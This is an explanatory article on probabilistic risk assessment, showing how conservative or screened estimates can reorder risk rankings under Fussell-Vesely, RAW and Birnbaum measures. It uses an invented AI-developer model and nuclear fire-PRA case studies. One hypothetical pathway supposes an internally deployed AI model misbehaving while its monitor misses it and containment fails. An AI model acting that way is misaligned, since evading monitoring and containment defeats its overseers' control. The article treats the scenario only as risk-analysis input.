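# Do crude or screened estimates distort which AI risk factors appear dominant?

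## What makes a risk factor dominant in a risk model?

A risk decomposition is a model that calculates the total risk of some harm from the probabilities, frequencies and harms of its parts. Engineers have used this method, called probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), on nuclear power plants for decades. They ask what can go wrong, how likely it is and what the consequences would be, and they estimate the total risk from the failure probabilities of pumps, valves and operators. Researchers now apply the method to artificial intelligence. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) describe AI risk modelling as both laying out the causal steps from a hazard to a harm and estimating how likely and how severe each scenario is. They treat a capability test score as an input to such a model and never its output, because nobody can tell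 from the score who would attack, what they would attack, or how harm would follow.

Analysts rank the parts of a risk model, and those ranked highest tend to get the safeguards, evaluations and research money. Many of the estimates behind these rankings are rough. Some are guesses or scores, some are deliberately cautious, and some models include estimates only for the scenarios that someone thought large enough to study. Whether rough estimates and missing scenarios change which factors appear dominant depends on how "dominant" is defined. Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) has several definitions, which can produce different rankings even when every number is exact.

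### Steps multiply, pathways add

A pathway is a set of events that together lead to the harm. PRA analysts find pathways with two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts from an initiating event, such as a burst pipe, and branches at each safety system according to whether it works. A fault tree works backwards from the harm, through AND and OR gates, to "basic events", which are failures that analysts don't break down further because they have no more detailed data. In a fault tree, a pathway is called a minimal cut set, which is a combination of basic events that is enough to cause the harm but would not be if any one of them were removed.

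Every step in a pathway has to happen, so the step probabilities multiply, and the pathway probabilities add up to the total. The small model below, including its numbers, is invented and covers one AI developer, one kind of serious harm and one year.

| Pathway | Steps | Annual probability | Share of total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A: misuse | attempt 0.20 × safeguard fails 0.05 × attack succeeds 0.10 | 0.0010 | 62.5% |
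| B: stolen model weights | theft 0.01 × harm follows 0.04 | 0.0004 | 25% |
| C: misbehaviour of an internally deployed model | misbehaviour 0.02 × monitor misses it 0.10 × containment fails 0.10 | 0.0002 | 12.5% |
| Total | | 0.0016 | 100% |

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI system, and anyone who has them can run the system without the developer's safeguards. A risk factor is one input to a risk model, and this risk model has eight.

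In each row, every probability after the first is conditional on the steps before it. The 0.10 for containment in pathway C is the chance that containment fails when the model has misbehaved and the monitor has already missed it. An analyst who took that 0.10 from tests of containment alone would be making the strong assumption that whatever fools the monitor does not also help defeat containment. Nuclear analysts explicitly model common causes of failure for this reason, such as bad fuel oil, which can stop two emergency generators at once. Touzet and colleagues complain that published attempts to quantify AI risk tend to overlook such dependencies.

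Adding the pathway probabilities is also an approximation, because it double-counts any year in which two pathways both occur. If the pathways are independent, the exact total here is 0.00159932, so the error from adding is negligible, but it grows when the probabilities are large.

The model also weights all harms equally. If the harm from stolen weights were ten times as bad as the other two, pathway B would contribute 0.004 in expected harm, compared with 0.001 for misuse, and would rank first without any change in probability.

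### What kind of number goes in

The 0.05 for a failing safeguard could be any of several kinds of estimate. A point estimate is a single value used for an uncertain quantity. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, prefers the mean of the quantity's probability distribution. A best estimate is meant to be neither too high nor too low. According to the NRC's *Glossary of Risk-Related Terms in Support of Risk-Informed Decisionmaking*, PRA analysts do not generally use that term, and people sometimes use it by mistake when they mean a point estimate or a mean. A conservative estimate is deliberately set on the high side of the risk. For the chance of an operator's error, the NRC's example of a conservative value is one that the true value is unlikely to exceed, while a "bounding" analysis would set the chance to 1. An analyst could instead use a distribution,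 which spreads weight over a range of values to express epistemic uncertainty, meaning uncertainty from lack of knowledge. The eight inputs above are point estimates, and within the invented model they are also the true values.

Analysts use "screened" to describe both estimates and lists. A screening value is a deliberately high trial estimate used to check whether an item matters. If the total barely changes even with that value, the analyst drops the item without further study. A screened list contains the items that remain. For example, if nobody has tested containment, the analyst might enter a screening value of 0.5 where the table has 0.10. That value stays in the model, too high, until somebody replaces it. If the developer instead disregards every pathway below 0.0003 a year, Pathway C disappears, and the resulting screened list contains no inflated numbers.

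A single model often contains the results of both practices. Screening in the NRC's sense includes selecting the more significant events for detailed analysis and analyzing the rest with less detailed, usually conservative methods. A ranking drawn from such a model therefore compares detailed estimates with rougher, usually conservative ones.

### Three ways to score a factor

An importance measure is a formula that scores how much a risk factor matters to the total risk. PRA analysts mostly use Fussell-Vesely importance (FV) and risk achievement worth (RAW), and sometimes Birnbaum importance. The shortest way to write them comes from Laitonen and Niemelä, in *Analyzing system changes with importance measure pairs*, two analysts at Finland's nuclear regulator. Pick a factor with probability X and write the total risk as R = aX + b, where aX is the sum of all pathways that contain the factor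 and b is everything else. Then:

- FV = aX / (aX + b), the share of total risk that runs through the factor's pathways.
- RAW = (a + b) / (aX + b), the total risk if the event is certain, divided by the present total.
- Birnbaum = a, the total risk if the event is certain minus the total if it is impossible.

Take theft of the weights. X is 0.01, a is 0.04 (the chance that harm follows a theft), and b is 0.0012, the sum of pathways A and C. FV is 0.0004 / 0.0016 = 0.25. RAW is 0.0412 / 0.0016 = 25.75. Birnbaum importance is 0.04. The same arithmetic for all eight factors gives:

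| Factor | Probability | FV | RAW | Birnbaum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A: attempt | 0.20 | 0.625 | 3.5 | 0.005 |
| A: safeguard fails | 0.05 | 0.625 | 12.875 | 0.02 |
| A: attack succeeds | 0.10 | 0.625 | 6.625 | 0.01 |
| B: theft | 0.01 | 0.25 | 25.75 | 0.04 |
| B: harm follows | 0.04 | 0.25 | 7.0 | 0.01 |
| C: misbehaviour | 0.02 | 0.125 | 7.125 | 0.01 |
| C: monitor misses it | 0.10 | 0.125 | 2.125 | 0.002 |
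| C: containment fails | 0.10 | 0.125 | 2.125 | 0.002 |

Readers can check a row with the identity RAW = 1 + FV × (1/X − 1), which Laitonen and Niemelä derive. For the failing safeguard, it gives 1 + 0.625 × 19 = 12.875.

FV ranks the three misuse factors first, while RAW and Birnbaum importance rank theft first and the failing safeguard second. All these scores are correct and come from the same eight numbers. FV measures how much of today's risk would go away if an event could never happen. Misuse carries most of today's risk, so its factors rank highest. RAW measures how many times higher the risk would be if an event were certain to happen or a defence were absent. Theft is rare, but only one further step stands between a theft and the harm, and a year with a certain theft would be almost 26 times as dangerous as an ordinary one. Birnbaum importance measures how much the total risk changes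 for a given change in one probability, whatever that probability is now.

The two measures disagree because they define an equal change differently. Borgonovo (2006), in *Differential, Criticality and Birnbaum Importance Measures*, proves that in PRA models FV ranks factors by the effect of equal proportional changes, and Birnbaum importance by the effect of equal absolute changes. Cutting the probability of an attempt by a tenth, from 0.20 to 0.18, lowers the total by 0.0001, while cutting the probability of theft by a tenth lowers it by 0.00004. The order reverses if each probability rises by one percentage point instead. Raising theft from 0.01 to 0.02 adds 0.0004 to the total, while raising attempts from 0.20 to 0.21 adds 0.00005. But one percentage point doubles the chance of theft and raises the chance of an attempt by only a twentieth, so whether the comparison is fair depends on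 what sort of change is likely.

RAW mostly follows Birnbaum importance, since RAW − 1 equals a(1 − X)/R and 1 − X is close to 1 for rare events. When factors have the same Birnbaum importance, the rarer event has the higher RAW, which is why three factors with a Birnbaum importance of 0.01 have slightly different RAWs.

The ranking in the Birnbaum column depends on the unit of time. Borgonovo warns against comparing the Birnbaum importance of an initiating event's frequency with that of a failure probability, as do Laitonen and Niemelä, because a frequency has a unit of time and a probability does not. The inputs to the invented model are all probabilities, but the first step of each pathway is the probability of an attempt within a year, so the problem still applies. If the model is restated per month, the chance of an attempt falls to roughly a twelfth, and the Birnbaum importance of the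 attack's success falls with it, from 0.01 to a little under 0.001. The Birnbaum importance of the attempt stays at 0.005, so the two swap places although nothing about the world has changed. The FV scores hardly change.

### Ties, and scores that move by themselves

If misuse were the only pathway, the total risk would be 0.001, the product of three numbers. Setting any of them to zero would remove the whole risk, so every factor has an FV of 1. Halving any of them would halve the total. By this standard, no step in a single chain can be more important than another, whatever the numbers are. *Epistemic Uncertainty in the Ranking and Categorization of Probabilistic Safety Assessment Model*, a January 2008 working paper, contains a less obvious version of this result.

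In that working paper, a product of three exponential terms depends on three different failure rates. All three rates have an FV of 1, so FV cannot distinguish between them, even though changing each by the same proportion would change the result by different amounts.

RAW does distinguish between the steps of a chain, but it adds little information. With one pathway, a step's RAW is 1/X, where X is its probability: 5 for the attempt, 20 for the failing safeguard and 10 for the attack's success. The least probable step therefore always ranks highest. This matters for AI because a scenario that runs step by step from a hazard to a harm is such a chain. Calling one of its steps "dominant" requires a further criterion, such as how much anyone can change the step's probability and at what cost (a developer can work on safeguards, while attackers decide whether to attack), or how much a better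 estimate would help whoever has to choose.

Where any one of several failures is enough by itself, RAW and Birnbaum importance produce the ties instead. Laitonen and Niemelä give the example of a water line that fails if its pipe, valve or pump fails, with probabilities of 0.00001, 0.0001 and 0.01 respectively. All three parts have a RAW of about 99 and a Birnbaum importance of 1, but their FV ranges from about 0.001 for the pipe to 0.989 for the pump.

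They then add a second valve and a second, better pump in parallel, and the line's failure probability drops from about 0.01 to 0.000021. The pipe is unchanged, but its FV climbs from 0.001 to 0.47 and its RAW from 99 to 47,400, because both measures divide by the line's failure probability. Its Birnbaum importance stays at 1, which is one of their reasons for preferring to plot Birnbaum importance against failure probability. The invented AI model behaves the same way. If improvements cut the safeguards' failure probability from 0.05 to 0.005, the total falls to 0.0007 and the FV of theft rises from 0.25 to 0.57, even though the weights are no more or less secure. A factor's FV and RAW always depend on all the other factors, including any errors in their estimates.

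### Groups of factors

The usual importance scores are weakest when a decision affects several factors at once, as real decisions often do. Cheok, Parry and Sherry (1998), in *Use of importance measures in risk-informed regulatory applications*, found no simple relationship between the importance of single components and the importance of a group of them. Some common measures are therefore unrealistic guides to how overall risk responds when parameter values change. Cheok and colleagues also pointed out that importance measures typically ignore parameter uncertainty.

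The monitor and the containment in pathway C show how large the gap can be. Each has a RAW of 2.125, the lowest in the table. If a single software fault disabled both, pathway C would have a probability of 0.02, the total would be 0.0214, and the RAW of the pair would be 13.375, higher than that of the failing safeguard. Adding the two separate increases would suggest a RAW of only 3.25. Sakurahara, Reihani and colleagues (2014), in *Analyzing Importance Measure Methodologies for Integrated Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, trace the problem to FV and RAW being "local", meaning that the analyst changes one input and holds the rest at their nominal values, so the measures miss interactions between inputs.

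Following Cheok and his co-authors, Borgonovo sets out what an analyst can do for a group. RAW needs a new run of the model with every member of the group failed, and a careful analyst also adjusts the remaining probabilities wherever they depend on those failures. Birnbaum importance has no group version, since it is a partial derivative and describes a change in one variable at a time. FV does extend to groups, as the share of risk in pathways that contain at least one member, but the rule for combining scores depends on the logic. For alternatives under an OR gate the FVs add; for steps under an AND gate the group has the same FV as each member. Theft and misbehaviour together have an FV of 0.375. The attempt and the failing safeguard together still have 0.625, because they share a pathway. (The eight FVs in the table sum to 2.75, so they are no way to divide up the risk.)

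American regulators met these problems when they began to sort plant equipment by importance. In *Importance Measures Derived from Probabilistic Risk Assessments* (2000), a letter to the NRC's chairman, the NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards called the definition of importance "somewhat arbitrary" and warned that a group can be significant when none of its members is. It quoted one scheme that rates equipment as highly significant if FV exceeds 0.005 and RAW exceeds 2, or if FV exceeds 0.1, or if RAW exceeds 100, and added that nobody knew how such cut-offs related to the actual frequency of accidents. All eight factors of the invented model would pass, which reflects where the cut-offs are set more than how important the factors are.

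The committee preferred to calculate how much each option changes the total risk, and to use importance measures only where that is too hard. The calculation is easy in a model this small. Preventing every theft of the weights would lower the total risk from 0.0016 to 0.0012, and so would cutting the misuse safeguard's failure rate from 5% to 3%.

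## How do deliberately high estimates change the ranking?

Real analysts never have true values like the invented model's eight inputs, and many use conservative estimates instead. This works for the total risk, since the result comes out too high rather than too low. It works much less well for the ranking, because each contributor's share depends on every other number in the model.

### Raising one pathway

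Suppose a pathway has a share s of the total risk R, and the analyst's estimate of that pathway is k times too high. The pathway now contributes ksR instead of sR, while everything else still contributes (1 − s)R. The new total is R(1 + (k − 1)s), and the pathway's apparent share is:

ks / (1 + (k − 1)s)

Suppose a pathway's true share of the total risk is s, and its probability is overestimated by a factor of k. Every other pathway keeps its probability, but its share is divided by 1 + (k − 1)s. The other pathways then look less important than they are, an effect nuclear analysts call masking.

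Suppose the developer in the invented model has plenty of data on attempted misuse but almost none on its own models misbehaving. To be safe, an analyst triples all three inputs of pathway C. Misbehaviour goes from 0.02 to 0.06, and the failure probabilities of the monitor and the containment each go from 0.10 to 0.30. None of these numbers looks absurd, but the calculation multiplies them, so pathway C becomes 27 times too high and its share rises from 12.5% to about 79%. Misuse drops from 62.5% to about 15% and stolen weights from 25% to about 6%, although neither has become less likely.

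A much smaller error would be enough to change the order. Pathway C is actually half as likely as B and a fifth as likely as A, so it overtakes B once k exceeds 2 and A once k exceeds 5. With three steps, this requires overestimating each input by about 26% to pass B, or 71% to pass A. Using the screening value of 0.5 for just one input, the untested containment, makes the estimate for pathway C five times too high and equal to the estimate for misuse.

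| Inputs | A: misuse | B: stolen weights | C: misbehaviour | Total per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True values | 62.5% | 25% | 12.5% | 0.0016 |
| Containment failure set to 0.5 | 41.7% | 16.7% | 41.7% | 0.0024 |
| C's three inputs tripled | 14.7% | 5.9% | 79.4% | 0.0068 |
| All eight inputs tripled | 75% | 10% | 15% | 0.036 |

Switching to another importance measure doesn't solve the problem. When the analyst triples C's inputs, misbehaviour ties for the highest FV and has the highest RAW (13.4) and Birnbaum importance (0.09). Theft previously ranked first on RAW and Birnbaum importance, but its RAW falls from 25.75 to 6.8. Its Birnbaum importance stays at 0.04, and misbehaviour overtakes it because misbehaviour's Birnbaum importance is the product of two other inputs that the analyst has tripled.

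### Raising everything by the same factor

Applying equal caution to every input can still change the ranking. In the last row of the table, the analyst has tripled all eight inputs. Pathways A and C have three steps each, so their estimates become 27 times too high, while B has two steps and its estimate becomes 9 times too high. B and C therefore change places.

Overestimating the probability of every step by a factor of c makes the estimate for a pathway of n steps too high by a factor of cⁿ, so each extra step adds another factor of c. B is truly twice as likely as C but has one step fewer, so C ranks above B once c exceeds 2.

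Analysts have some choice in how many steps they divide a pathway into. In the second step of pathway B, harm follows a theft with probability 0.04. Splitting that step into two, each with probability 0.2, leaves the pathway's overall probability unchanged. But when every input is tripled, pathway B now comes to 0.0108 instead of 0.0036, and the three shares return to exactly 62.5%, 25% and 12.5%. A ranking built from uniformly cautious inputs therefore depends on how many steps each pathway is divided into. Tripling every step makes a three-step scenario 27 times too high and a ten-step scenario about 59,000 times too high.

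The Safety Directors Forum's *Appropriate Conservatism in Safety Cases* (2015), a guide for the British nuclear industry, gives a similar example. If three inputs to a radiation dose calculation are each ten times worse than their best estimates, the calculated dose is 1,000 times too high, and analysts often don't recognize this effect. The guide also warns that mixing conservative and best-estimate elements in one probabilistic model can distort where the highest risks appear to be.

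Analysts who apply the same conservative policy to every estimate rarely apply the same multiplier. El-Shanawany (2014), in *Understanding Relative Risk*, says that conservative values in nuclear work are usually attempts to estimate the 95th percentile, which the true value has only a 5% chance of exceeding. That might be twice the median for a well-studied pump and ten times the median for a poorly understood human action. Poorly understood pathways therefore get the largest multipliers and tend to move up the ranking. Because a probability cannot exceed 1, an attempt with a probability of 0.20 can also rise at most fivefold, while a theft with a probability of 0.01 can rise a hundredfold.

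Multiplying high percentiles can give an estimate at an even higher percentile. In one of El-Shanawany's examples, the product of two uncertain probabilities has a 95th percentile of 0.0000037. Multiplying their separate 95th percentiles gives 0.000014, which is almost four times as high and is the 99th percentile of the product. The result is therefore more cautious than the inputs, and this gap tends to widen with each further uncertain step.

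### Caution about a barrier hides what it is worth

In El-Shanawany's main example, a system has two independent safety barriers and fails only if both fail. Operators occasionally take one barrier out of service for maintenance. The example compares how much of the year's risk falls in those hours under a best estimate of 0.001 for each barrier's failure and under a conservative estimate of 0.01.

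| | Best estimate | Conservative estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each barrier fails | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| System fails, both barriers in service | 0.000001 | 0.0001 |
| System fails, one barrier removed | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| Increase from removing a barrier | 1,000-fold | 100-fold |
| Share of annual risk from 12 hours of maintenance | 58% | 12% |
| Share of annual risk from 4 days of maintenance | 92% | 53% |

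The formula for an inflated pathway also gives the shares in the last two rows. Here s is about 0.00137, the fraction of a year in twelve hours, and k is how many times higher the risk is during those hours. The share is 58% when k is 1,000 and 12% when k is 100.

Every absolute number in the conservative column errs on the safe side, but together they dangerously understate the risk of maintenance relative to normal operation. This happens for the same reason that pathways B and C changed places. With both barriers in service, the calculation multiplies two inflated values, so the result is 100 times too high. During maintenance, it includes only one inflated value, so the result is 10 times too high. A plant manager relying on the conservative model would think that the 12 hours of maintenance carried an eighth of the year's risk, when they carry more than half.

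El-Shanawany proves this for any number of independent barriers. A barrier's RAW is the factor by which risk increases when that barrier is removed. In a single pathway, it equals 1 divided by the barrier's own failure probability, so a higher estimate of that probability always makes the increase look smaller. High estimates for the other barriers cancel out. The proof doesn't cover common causes of failure. El-Shanawany expects the result to hold for more complex fault trees but leaves a definitive proof to later work.

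The effect is weaker in a model with several pathways, but it is still there. In the invented model, the containment has a RAW of 2.125 with true values and only 1.42 with the screening value of 0.5. The screening value also raises the containment's FV from 0.125 to 0.42, because it makes pathway C look more dangerous. The same cautious estimate therefore makes the containment look more important by FV and less important by RAW, and the lower RAW could persuade a developer that an untested defence is hardly worth having.

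A single cautious input can also change which contributor ranks first. In *Propagating Uncertainty in Phenomenological Analysis into Probabilistic Safety Analysis*, El-Shanawany considers operators at a gas-cooled reactor who must inject nitrogen to keep it shut down if some control rods fail to drop. A conservative analysis gives them three hours and a 0.001 chance of failing to act in time. In a small illustrative fault tree, this makes operator failure the largest contributor, at 49.8%, ahead of a valve failing to open, at 44.8%. When El-Shanawany instead spreads the available time over 3 to 24 hours, with half the weight on 12 to 18, operator failure drops to second at 30.2% and the valve rises to 62.1%.

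El-Shanawany chose the weights for illustration, and the paper gives two different values for the new mean failure probability, 0.000648 and 0.000438. The ranking reverses with either value, because both are below the valve's probability of 0.0009, while the conservative value was only about 10% above it.

El-Shanawany suggests that analysts keep using conservative values partly because few people would challenge a high number, while anybody can attack a best estimate. But a best estimate given alone doesn't show how uncertain it is, since two quantities can have the same mean even when one is well known and the other is mostly guesswork. El-Shanawany therefore recommends reporting best estimates with full uncertainty distributions.

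### Fire models of three American plants

Invented examples can show that distortion is possible, but not how large it gets in practice. Fire models of nuclear plants provide better evidence, because American engineers have repeatedly revised the models' cautious inputs and recalculated the results. The models follow guidance that the NRC and the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the power industry's research body, issued jointly in 2005. The NRC later acknowledged that plants began using the method before anyone had fully piloted it.

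*Characterizing Fire PRA Quantitative Models* (Saunders and Burns, 2014) uses the fire models of three operating plants with different designs to estimate each plant's core damage frequency at three levels of caution. Core damage frequency is the expected number of accidents a year that seriously damage the reactor core. The "upper bound" strictly follows the 2005 guidance. The "nominal" estimate applies later clarifications and test results in four areas. The "lower bound" changes those four areas and six more, some of which had no revised guidance.

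The upper bounds exceeded one core-damage accident in 10,000 years. The nominal estimates all fell below that level, and overall the reductions reached about a factor of ten. Saunders and Burns also made each of the ten changes separately, which reduced the estimated core damage frequency from fire as follows:

| Change to the model | Plant 1 | Plant 2 | Plant 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Newer data on how often fires start | 21% | 25% | 21% |
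| More credit for controls on temporary fuel, such as rubbish | 3% | 11% | 7% |
| Newer data on damaged circuits that trigger equipment | 41% | 22% | 30% |
| Different treatment for different types of electrical cabinet | 65% | 8% | 12% |
| Fire crews can stop a fire from growing | 64% | 1% | 4% |
| Smaller cabinet fires | 69% | 72% | 34% |
| Operators err no more than in accidents without fire | 46% | 13% | 13% |
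| No automatic assumption that a fire shuts down the reactor | 21% | 4% | 13% |
| Smoke and heat never drive operators from the control room | 10% | 0% | 2% |
| Operators can restore outside power | 10% | 18% | 1% |

(The reductions overlap, so they don't add up. Those for Plant 1 sum to 350%.)

If the original caution had raised every estimate by the same factor, the three numbers in each row would be similar. They nearly are in the first row, but in the rows on cabinet types and fire growth, the reductions are about 65% at Plant 1 and far less at the others. The growth rule in the 2005 guidance shows how this happens. Under that rule, the probability that a fire remains unsuppressed never drops below 0.001, however long it burns. NRC reviewers took this to mean that a fire might keep growing until it destroyed a whole room. That assumption greatly raises the risk estimate where one room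 contains cables for many safety systems, but barely changes it where the cables are spread out. The same cautious rule therefore multiplied the estimates for different pathways by different amounts, depending on the plant's layout.

The leading contributors changed too. At one plant, a single room of electrical equipment accounted for about half the fire risk under the upper-bound inputs, but the gap between it and other locations narrowed as Saunders and Burns made the inputs less cautious. In another breakdown, fires in switchgear (the heavy switches and breakers that distribute power) accounted for about half. With less cautious inputs, explosive electrical faults and two other types of cabinet that the original guidance had grouped with switchgear became more prominent.

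The largest reported shift was in a scenario involving a fire in temporarily stored material, which rose from about 5% of one plant's fire risk to about 40%. Masking alone could explain this. If the scenario's frequency stayed the same, the plant's total fire risk must have fallen about eightfold, which is within the range of reductions that Saunders and Burns found.

There are good reasons to doubt the lower-bound ranking. Saunders and Burns worked for ERIN Engineering, a consultancy that had developed the disputed method for cabinet types. They looked only for places where the inputs might be too high, so the estimates could only go down. Several of their alternatives simply assume the favourable case, for example that cabinet fires are too small to damage nearby cables. Nobody knows the true ranking for these plants, and the results show only how strongly the ranking depends on how cautious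 the assumptions are.

Removing the known cautious assumptions from an estimate may not produce a best estimate either. The Safety Directors Forum describes a British operator whose worst-case radiation doses were about 200 times its best estimates. When the operator reviewed the best estimates, it found that they contained so many cautious assumptions that they were suitable as conservative values.

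### Why the regulator kept the cautious inputs

According to Saunders and Burns, the NRC refused to endorse lower heat release rates for cabinet fires because it was planning new fire tests. It did accept newer data on how often fires start, provided that plants also reported results with the old data and dealt with any change in what looked significant. It also declined to endorse the consultants' method for cabinet types. A dissenting member of the industry's review panel had argued that detailed fire modelling under the existing guidance would give comparable results, but Saunders and Burns dispute this.

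In one case, the evidence suggested that the existing guidance made estimates too low rather than too high. The guidance had let analysts halve the failure probability of certain control circuits. Tests did not support the reduction, and the NRC stopped accepting it in 2013.

In *Fire PRA Maturity and Realism*, four NRC staff members, including Siu and Coyne, acknowledge that analysts may use conservative assumptions to make up for weak knowledge, and call the extent of this practice a key controversy. They tried to check the fire models against experience. No American reactor had suffered core damage from a fire, so they used near misses, each weighted by the estimated probability that it would have led to core damage.

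The answer depended almost entirely on one event, the 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama. The record implied a somewhat higher mean risk than the fire models did when it included Browns Ferry, and a much lower risk when it didn't. Siu and colleagues thought excluding the fire was probably more accurate, because plants had made many changes since. They took this as mild support for the view that the models were conservative, but could not estimate by how much. They were also uneasy about discarding an accident because its causes had been fixed. One lesson of Browns Ferry was to use water promptly on electrical fires, yet reluctance to do so still delayed firefighters at another plant in 1995.

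In applications covering 20 reactors, fire made up about 70% of the estimated core damage frequency on average. If the fire estimates were three times too high and the other estimates were correct, fire's true share would be about 44%, and it would no longer outweigh all other causes combined.

Cautious estimates also save work. A fire model can contain thousands of scenarios, and the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Fire Probabilistic Safety Assessment for Nuclear Power Plants* (2019) describes the level of realism as often a trade-off between modelling effort and the needs of the plant. Sometimes safety requires caution too. The Safety Directors Forum gives the example of a liquid whose radioactivity varies. At the top of the range the liquid would heat itself, so an analyst who used the average would miss entire accident sequences.

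### What later fire tests did to the estimates

The NRC and EPRI spent the following years replacing rough fire inputs. Their joint report on electrical cabinets supplemented the 2005 heat release rates. A second volume, the NRC's *Refining and Characterizing Heat Release Rates From Electrical Enclosures During Fire* (2019), offered more realistic methods for motors, transformers and the main control board. The NRC also reviewed records of real cabinet fires to update its assumptions about how these fires grow and how quickly staff put them out.

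The most informative revision concerned high-energy arcing faults, which are violent electrical discharges in high-power equipment. The 2005 guidance and a 2010 supplement defined a zone around the equipment where analysts assumed everything would fail. An NRC-led international test campaign from 2014 to 2016 revealed an unexpected hazard from aluminium parts. NRC staff later decided that the data did not justify treating aluminium differently from copper. But they concluded that the damage zones needed to change, and that the zones around some bus ducts (enclosed metal bars that carry heavy current) could be much larger than the guidance implied.

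Rodriguez and Weerakkody (2022), in *High Energy Arcing Faults LIC-504 Team Recommendations*, compared the old and new methods at two plants. Their estimates, in core-damage accidents per million years of operation, were:

| | Old method | New method |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plant 1: switchgear | 13 | 1.7 |
| Plant 1: bus ducts | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Plant 1: total | 14 | 2.2 |
| Plant 2: switchgear | 0.37 | 0.87 |
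| Plant 2: bus ducts | 0.14 | 33 |
| Plant 2: total | 0.51 | 34 |

Under the new method, the estimate of arcing-fault risk fell about sixfold at Plant 1, partly because the method gives credit for fire barriers around cables. At Plant 2 it rose about 67-fold. Switchgear accounted for nearly three-quarters of Plant 2's arcing-fault risk under the old method, but bus ducts account for about 97% under the new one. Part of the Plant 2 figure is extrapolated from the ducts that staff inspected. However, when staff tried larger damage zones at Plant 1, to represent plants with slower circuit protection, bus ducts overtook switchgear there too, at 9.4 against 1.7.

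Rodriguez and Weerakkody found no overall increase in risk large enough to justify new regulation. But the revision is more troubling for the ranking than ordinary over-caution, because the old method erred in both directions. Engineers had criticised the 2005 guidance for years as too conservative, and for switchgear at Plant 1 they were right. For bus ducts at Plant 2, however, the old method gave a value more than 200 times lower than the new one. Scaling down all the fire estimates to correct for over-caution would have understated the risk from bus ducts even more.

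### What a conservative analysis can still establish

Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues (2017) warn in the NRC's *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* that conservative assessments exaggerate some initiating events, equipment failures and accident sequences, and may mask the contributors that matter. They consider such assessments of limited use wherever a decision relies on relative importance.

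Screening makes caution uneven within a single model. So does a practice that Drouin and colleagues describe in fire models, where analysts sometimes treat a working safety system as unavailable because tracing all its cables would take too long. They point out that adding up the risks from fires, earthquakes and equipment failures is mathematically sound, but combining importance scores from models with different levels of caution does not give reliable scores. They recommend giving decision-makers the separate results alongside the total.

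They consider a conservative analysis useful mainly for showing that a risk is small. If a deliberately high estimate is still below the level that would affect a decision, the true value is too, and a more accurate estimate is unnecessary. Suppose the AI developer in the invented model will accept up to 0.01 a year from internal misbehaviour. The tripled inputs give 0.0054, which is 27 times too high but still shows that the risk is acceptable. An estimate of 0.02 would not show whether the risk was acceptable, since the true value could be above or below the limit. Drouin and colleagues add that the closer the results come to a limit, the more convincing the argument has to be.

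The same reasoning can preserve part of a ranking. If the analyst triples only the containment's failure probability, pathway C comes to 0.0006. Misuse has a realistic estimate of 0.001, so pathway C must rank below it. Stolen weights have a realistic estimate of 0.0004, so pathway C could rank above or below them. Both conclusions depend on the cautious estimate really being too high, and analysts who trusted the old damage zones around bus ducts would have been wrong to assume this.

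## What is lost when small contributors are left out?

Dropping an item whose high estimate is still small usually changes the total very little. The ranking of factors can change much more, because a single factor may appear in many of the dropped items. A factor that appears only in dropped items has an FV of 0 and a RAW of 1 in the remaining model, whatever its true values are.

### How analysts justify dropping an item

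Drouin and colleagues describe a process that starts with simple arguments and moves to ones that take more work. The analyst first looks for a qualitative reason to leave an event out. For example, an avalanche can't reach a plant in the middle of a desert, and some events may already be counted under another heading. Meeting the licensing standards for a hazard is not enough, because the calculated risk might still be significant. An analyst also can't drop a scenario just because operators might step in and fix the problem, and must instead include that possibility in a calculation.

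If no qualitative reason justifies leaving a contributor out, the analyst tries a bounding calculation, which combines the worst credible outcome with the highest credible frequency. For a fire in one room, the analyst assumes that every fire destroys everything there and that nothing puts it out. If the result is too high to ignore, the analyst replaces some worst-case assumptions with cautious ones. The last stage is a realistic but limited analysis, which might drop some of the accident sequences that follow an event.

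The main numerical criteria are:

| Item | When an analyst may drop it |
| --- | --- |
| Initiating event | It occurs less than once in 100 million years |
| Initiating event that neither bypasses the containment building nor damages the core directly | It occurs less than once in 10 million years, and its frequency is below 1% of the core damage frequency from internal events |
| Initiating event that damages the core only if two independent sets of safety equipment also fail | It occurs less than once in a million years, and its frequency is below 10% of the same total |
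| Room or area in a fire model | It contributes less than one core-damage accident in 10 million years, with a stricter limit for large early releases of radioactivity; all dropped areas together stay below 5% of the fire total |
| Component | It is at least 100 times less likely to fail than another component whose failure has the same effect |
| Accident sequence | It stays below 1% of the hazard's core damage frequency, and all dropped sequences together stay below 5% |

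The frequency of an initiating event is enough for the first test because an event cannot cause more accidents than the number of times it occurs. But when a hazard comes in different sizes, the rarity of the largest does not justify ignoring the others. The largest flood a plant is designed for may be too rare to matter while the 100-year flood is not, so Drouin and colleagues require analysts to check smaller, more frequent versions before dropping the whole hazard. Similarly, an AI developer that dismissed theft of its model weights by a foreign intelligence service as too rare would still have to consider theft by ordinary criminals.

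### Why small items need a joint limit

Suppose twenty scenarios each account for 0.9% of the total risk. Each is small enough to be dropped under the 1% test, but together they account for 18%. If all twenty require the same monitor to fail, that failure has an FV of at least 18%. If the monitor fails with probability 0.01, its RAW is at least 1 + 0.18 × 99, or nearly 19. A model that omits the twenty scenarios might give the same failure an FV of 0 and a RAW of 1.

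With the 5% joint limit, the analyst can drop only five of the twenty, and the monitor's FV comes to 13.5/95.5, or about 14%. Drouin and colleagues also want this limit because an analyst could otherwise split any large accident sequence into pieces until each was below 1%. If the dropped sequences add up to more than 5%, the joint limit takes precedence and the analyst has to lower the 1% threshold.

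Even so, the limit controls error in the total better than error in the ranking. An analyst could follow both rules and still drop just under 5% of the risk, all of it involving one factor that appears nowhere else. That factor would be missing from the ranking even though its true FV was almost ten times the 0.005 that one American scheme uses as part of its test for highly significant equipment.

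Analysts can partly address this by looking for shared causes before they drop anything. An earthquake that breaks one pump may well break others of the same type. The screening criterion for components does not apply to a part that serves two systems. Drouin and colleagues also suggest a floor of 1 in 100,000 for the joint probability of several operator errors in one sequence, unless a detailed analysis supports a lower figure. A model might miss a link between those errors, and they give the example of an operator who has a medical problem during the accident.

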